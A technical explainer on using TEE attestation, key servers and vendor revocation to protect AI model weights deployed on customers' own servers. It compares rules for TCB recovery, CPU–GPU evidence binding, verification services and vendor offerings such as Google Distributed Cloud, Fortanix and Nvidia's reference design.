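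Refusing a whole product line hurts more honest customers than any other rule, so a developer should reserve it for leaks that the vendor can't repair, such as the leak of Milan's root seeds.

The table shows which honest customers each rule can cut off and how the rule works at a site without an internet connection. One check in the table, which ties the CPU's evidence to the GPU's, needs a longer explanation.

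| Rule | Honest customers it can cut off | At an isolated site |
|---|---|---|
| Early Intel data | Those still testing an update, and those with processors past the end of servicing | Takes effect when somebody brings in the new data |
| The developer's own minimum versions | Those whose server maker has not released the BIOS | Works, but somebody has to bring in each new minimum |
| One-day limit on cached data | Everybody, during a long outage at the vendor | Needs a delivery every day |
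| Enrolled chips | Those who have just replaced or reset hardware | Works, but each replacement needs an updated list |
| Refusing a product line | Every owner of that line | Works without a connection |
| Tying CPU and GPU evidence together | Those with mixed or recently replaced GPUs | Works without a connection |

At an isolated site, where the key server is in the customer's building, somebody has to bring in new data about 12 times a year under a 30-day limit, or about 52 times under a seven-day limit. If a delivery doesn't arrive in time, the key server should stop releasing keys. Otherwise a customer could keep an old policy in force by refusing deliveries. The customer must also be unable to set the key server's clock back, because that would make old data look fresh.

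The on-site key server also needs protection, since it holds the model's key. If the developer runs it in a TEE on another of the customer's servers, a physical attack on that server could expose that key directly. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, doesn't depend on the TEE, but it can only apply the policy and revocation data it has received.

### Do the CPU and GPU evidence belong together?

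A key server that receives a good CPU report and a good GPU report can't assume that they describe the same machine. In Intel's procedure for attesting both, the GPU can be local or remote, as long as its driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A customer could alter the GPU that the VM uses and try to send a report from an unaltered one.

The software in the VM can prevent this, because the CPU has measured it. It should collect the GPU's report itself, over the encrypted link it will use for the weights. It then puts a hash of that report, together with the nonce and its public key, into the 64-byte field of the CPU's report. The key server recomputes the hash from the GPU report it received. A match shows that the attested VM collected the same GPU report.

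The developer can add a second check at enrolment. Intel's sample results include an identifier for each GPU, so the key server can record which GPUs go with which processor and refuse any other combination. Customers would then need the developer's approval whenever they replaced a GPU.

Honest customers can fail these checks by accident. Intel's C attestation client returns an error if any GPU in a server is of an unsupported type, so a customer who adds an older graphics card could lose access to the model. Intel's results for several GPUs also have a different layout from its older results for one. A developer's rule to refuse any GPU with a warning might miss the warning if the developer hasn't updated the rule for the new layout.

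A relay can also make a connection to an attested server end at a compromised machine without the client noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that exposed this problem. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented it. Affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta built for WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. An IETF working group is now using formal verification, which checks a protocol's design mathematically, in its work on the standards.

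SC Media doesn't describe the seven methods, so it is unclear whether any of them resembles the exchange in the running example, where the key server encrypts the model's key to a public key inside the CPU's report. A machine that took over that connection couldn't decrypt the model's key, as long as the private key had stayed inside the attested VM. A developer should therefore never send the model's key protected only by the connection. A list of enrolled chips also helps, because the report then has to come from one of the customer's own processors.

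### What the vendor decides

The vendor decides whether a finding counts as a flaw. AMD decided that the extraction of Milan's root seed needed no action, and Intel and AMD both place physical attacks outside their threat models. A developer who disagrees can refuse the affected chips. That is practical for Milan, since newer generations exist, but some physical attacks work on current servers from both companies, and refusing all of those would leave the developer with few machines.

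The vendor also decides when developers learn of a flaw, usually long after server makers have received the fix. Developers who follow only CVE numbers could miss some problems. Nvidia assigns CVE numbers to resolved issues in its product code that require customers to download a fix. A download would not repair a leaked GPU identity key, so a leak might never receive a number.

The vendor has a conflict of interest when it decides which keys to revoke. Its customers are the companies that own the servers, and a broad revocation would disable hardware they bought in good faith. The model developer may never have bought anything from the vendor. The vendor therefore has a reason to revoke narrowly and late, although there is no public evidence that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has delayed a revocation for this reason.

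Vendors can also cut off lawful users, either by mistake, as Intel did in 2025, or through a policy such as Intel's end-of-servicing dates. A developer can overrule the vendor on version numbers by writing a more lenient rule. It could in principle also accept an individual revoked certificate, but it should do so only if the vendor confirms that the revocation was a mistake, because the vendor has declared that key unsafe. No owner appears to have contested a revocation publicly.

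### Reporting a leaked key and getting notice

The channel for reporting a leak depends on the vendor. Intel asks people who suspect misuse of an attestation key to contact its product security team. For general reports, Nvidia asks server makers to contact their Nvidia programme manager and anyone who reports by email to encrypt the message with its public key. Its device identity site has a separate page for reporting a compromise, which looks like the better choice for a leaked GPU key. Shen and Qin sent AMD an ordinary vulnerability report about the root seed and received an answer after 21 days.

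The developer should store every attestation report it accepts, along with the certificates, so that it has evidence when it reports a problem to the vendor. Attestation reports are small, so storing them costs almost nothing. The developer should send Intel the certificate's serial number, AMD the chip's identifier, and Nvidia the issuer and serial number of the GPU's certificate.

The developer can also check its stored attestation reports against each new revocation list a vendor publishes, to find out whether it ever released the model's key to a chip that the vendor has since revoked. It can't get the weights back, but it will know which customer to question and which later models to withhold.

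No public contract appears to commit Intel, AMD or Nvidia to giving a model developer advance notice of a revocation, or to acting on a reported leak within a fixed time. Some narrower terms exist, including a licence agreement and product-specific terms listed in the table of contents of Nvidia's *OCSP Service*. A developer should read both before relying on the service. Intel warns that Nvidia doesn't guarantee the availability of its remote attestation service to users without an access key. Nvidia's device identity site also lists a section on certificate policies, which normally set out the grounds for revoking a certificate.

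The developer has more control over its contract with the customer. It can require the customer to install security updates within a set number of days, allow repeated attestation, and report hardware replacements in advance. The contract should also state how much notice the customer gets before the key server starts refusing its machine, and who bears the loss if the vendor made a mistake.

### Does a separate verification service help?

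A separate service can take over much of the work, but it still relies on data that the chip vendor signs. *Attestable Audit* explicitly treats the vendor's certificates as trusted and names the hardware vendor as the usual issuer of certificates and revocation lists. One such service, Automata, publishes Intel's attestation data for blockchain programs. According to Automata's documentation, the service returns Intel's evaluation numbers with a signature. It also offers a "standard" number that is at least 12 months old, which reproduces Intel's delay.

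Some verification services are less independent of the chipmakers than they look. Trust Authority belongs to Intel, and it normally passes GPU evidence to Nvidia. For an Intel server with Nvidia GPUs, both the evidence and the verdict therefore come from the companies that made the chips. Trust Authority can also use a local verifier for the GPUs. In June 2026, Intel wrote that it was still improving the local verifier's error handling and that later releases would match Nvidia's service. Until then, a developer should test what the local verifier returns when Nvidia's manifest and certificate services don't respond.

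Developers can also run open-source verifiers such as Trustee and Veraison, which remove the need to trust another company's verdict. But according to *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), both verifiers use a separate plug-in for each type of hardware, and the operator has to keep every plug-in up to date. The plug-ins process data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in one can compromise the verifier's results for all hardware.

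The alternative, TrustMee, has the machine under attestation identify the code that can check its evidence. The verifier runs that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the code can do. The verifier records a hash of the code in its signed result, and the developer's policy decides whether to trust that code. For AMD's SEV-SNP, the approach added less than three milliseconds when the verifier used hardware-accelerated cryptography.

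The design makes it easier to support new hardware safely, but it doesn't address leaked keys. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that nobody can make a TEE produce a valid attestation with false claims, but a customer with an extracted key can forge one.

A separate service could still help with silent leaks. Because it receives requests from many developers' customers, it could detect the same chip appearing under two different customers, which no single developer would see. The developer would then depend on the service to protect its signing key, since anyone who stole it could approve any machine. Swidowski and colleagues accept that customers may delegate verification, but insist that customers remain responsible for deciding whether to trust a machine.

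### Developers that already ship sealed models

Google is the largest developer known to offer its main models this way. Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Gemini models on servers in their own data centres. Google says the platform supports confidential computing with Intel TDX on the CPUs and Nvidia's confidential mode on the GPUs, and lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash among the available models. Dell, which supplies servers for the product, says the models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. Nvidia says the product also covers sites with no outside network connection.

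Google describes this as a fully managed service with updates that need no work from the customer. If those updates include server firmware, Google can install a security fix without waiting for the customer, which would remove one of the main delays after a flaw is disclosed. The customer still has physical access to the servers, and at a disconnected site somebody has to bring in the updates.

Google Cloud also describes extending Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests privately, to Google servers with TDX and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Google holds these machines, so Apple doesn't face the problem of a customer who owns the server and wants the model.

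Smaller developers can buy the sealing as a product. Fortanix packages the encrypted model in a confidential VM and releases the decryption keys only after checking both the CPU and the GPU. It quotes Kuba Abramczyk, an engineer at one model developer, as saying that the product lets government, healthcare and finance organisations run the developer's models on their own servers.

Fortanix says its software checks firmware versions against a list of approved ones. A developer considering the product should ask who updates that list after a TCB recovery, and how quickly. If the match has to be exact, customers who install a fix before the list includes it could lose access.

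Nvidia publishes a reference design for developers who want to build the system themselves. It says the design keeps the model provider in exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises. The design divides the work among several parties, and the table combines their roles from the two editions of Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, one for virtual machines and one for containers.

| Party | Responsible for | Should not receive |
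|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The approved software, its expected measurements and the policy for releasing the model's key | Control of the customer's infrastructure or access to its data |
| Platform operator | The host, firmware updates, the launch of the VM and incident response | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Attestation software, patches and enforcement of key release | Model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |

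In the running example, the customer operates the platform, so it installs the firmware fixes and might also gain by delaying them. Only the model provider's key policy can force the customer to update. A developer should compare its own plans for a TCB recovery or a revoked GPU with the chapters in Nvidia's design on the key-release flow and on operations and failure handling.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the security company Irregular have published a paper that, according to Irregular, covers the principles for running a model whose weights are protected by confidential computing. In the paper, Anthropic lists the model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, as one of three parties typically involved.

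No developer that ships sealed models to customers appears to have published its rules for TCB recovery. Those rules would cover which firmware versions its key server requires, how long customers have to update after a disclosure, and what happens to the model when a vendor revokes a customer's chip. Developers may put these terms in private contracts, but outsiders can't tell whether a sealed model on a customer's server would stop running after a revocation, or how soon.
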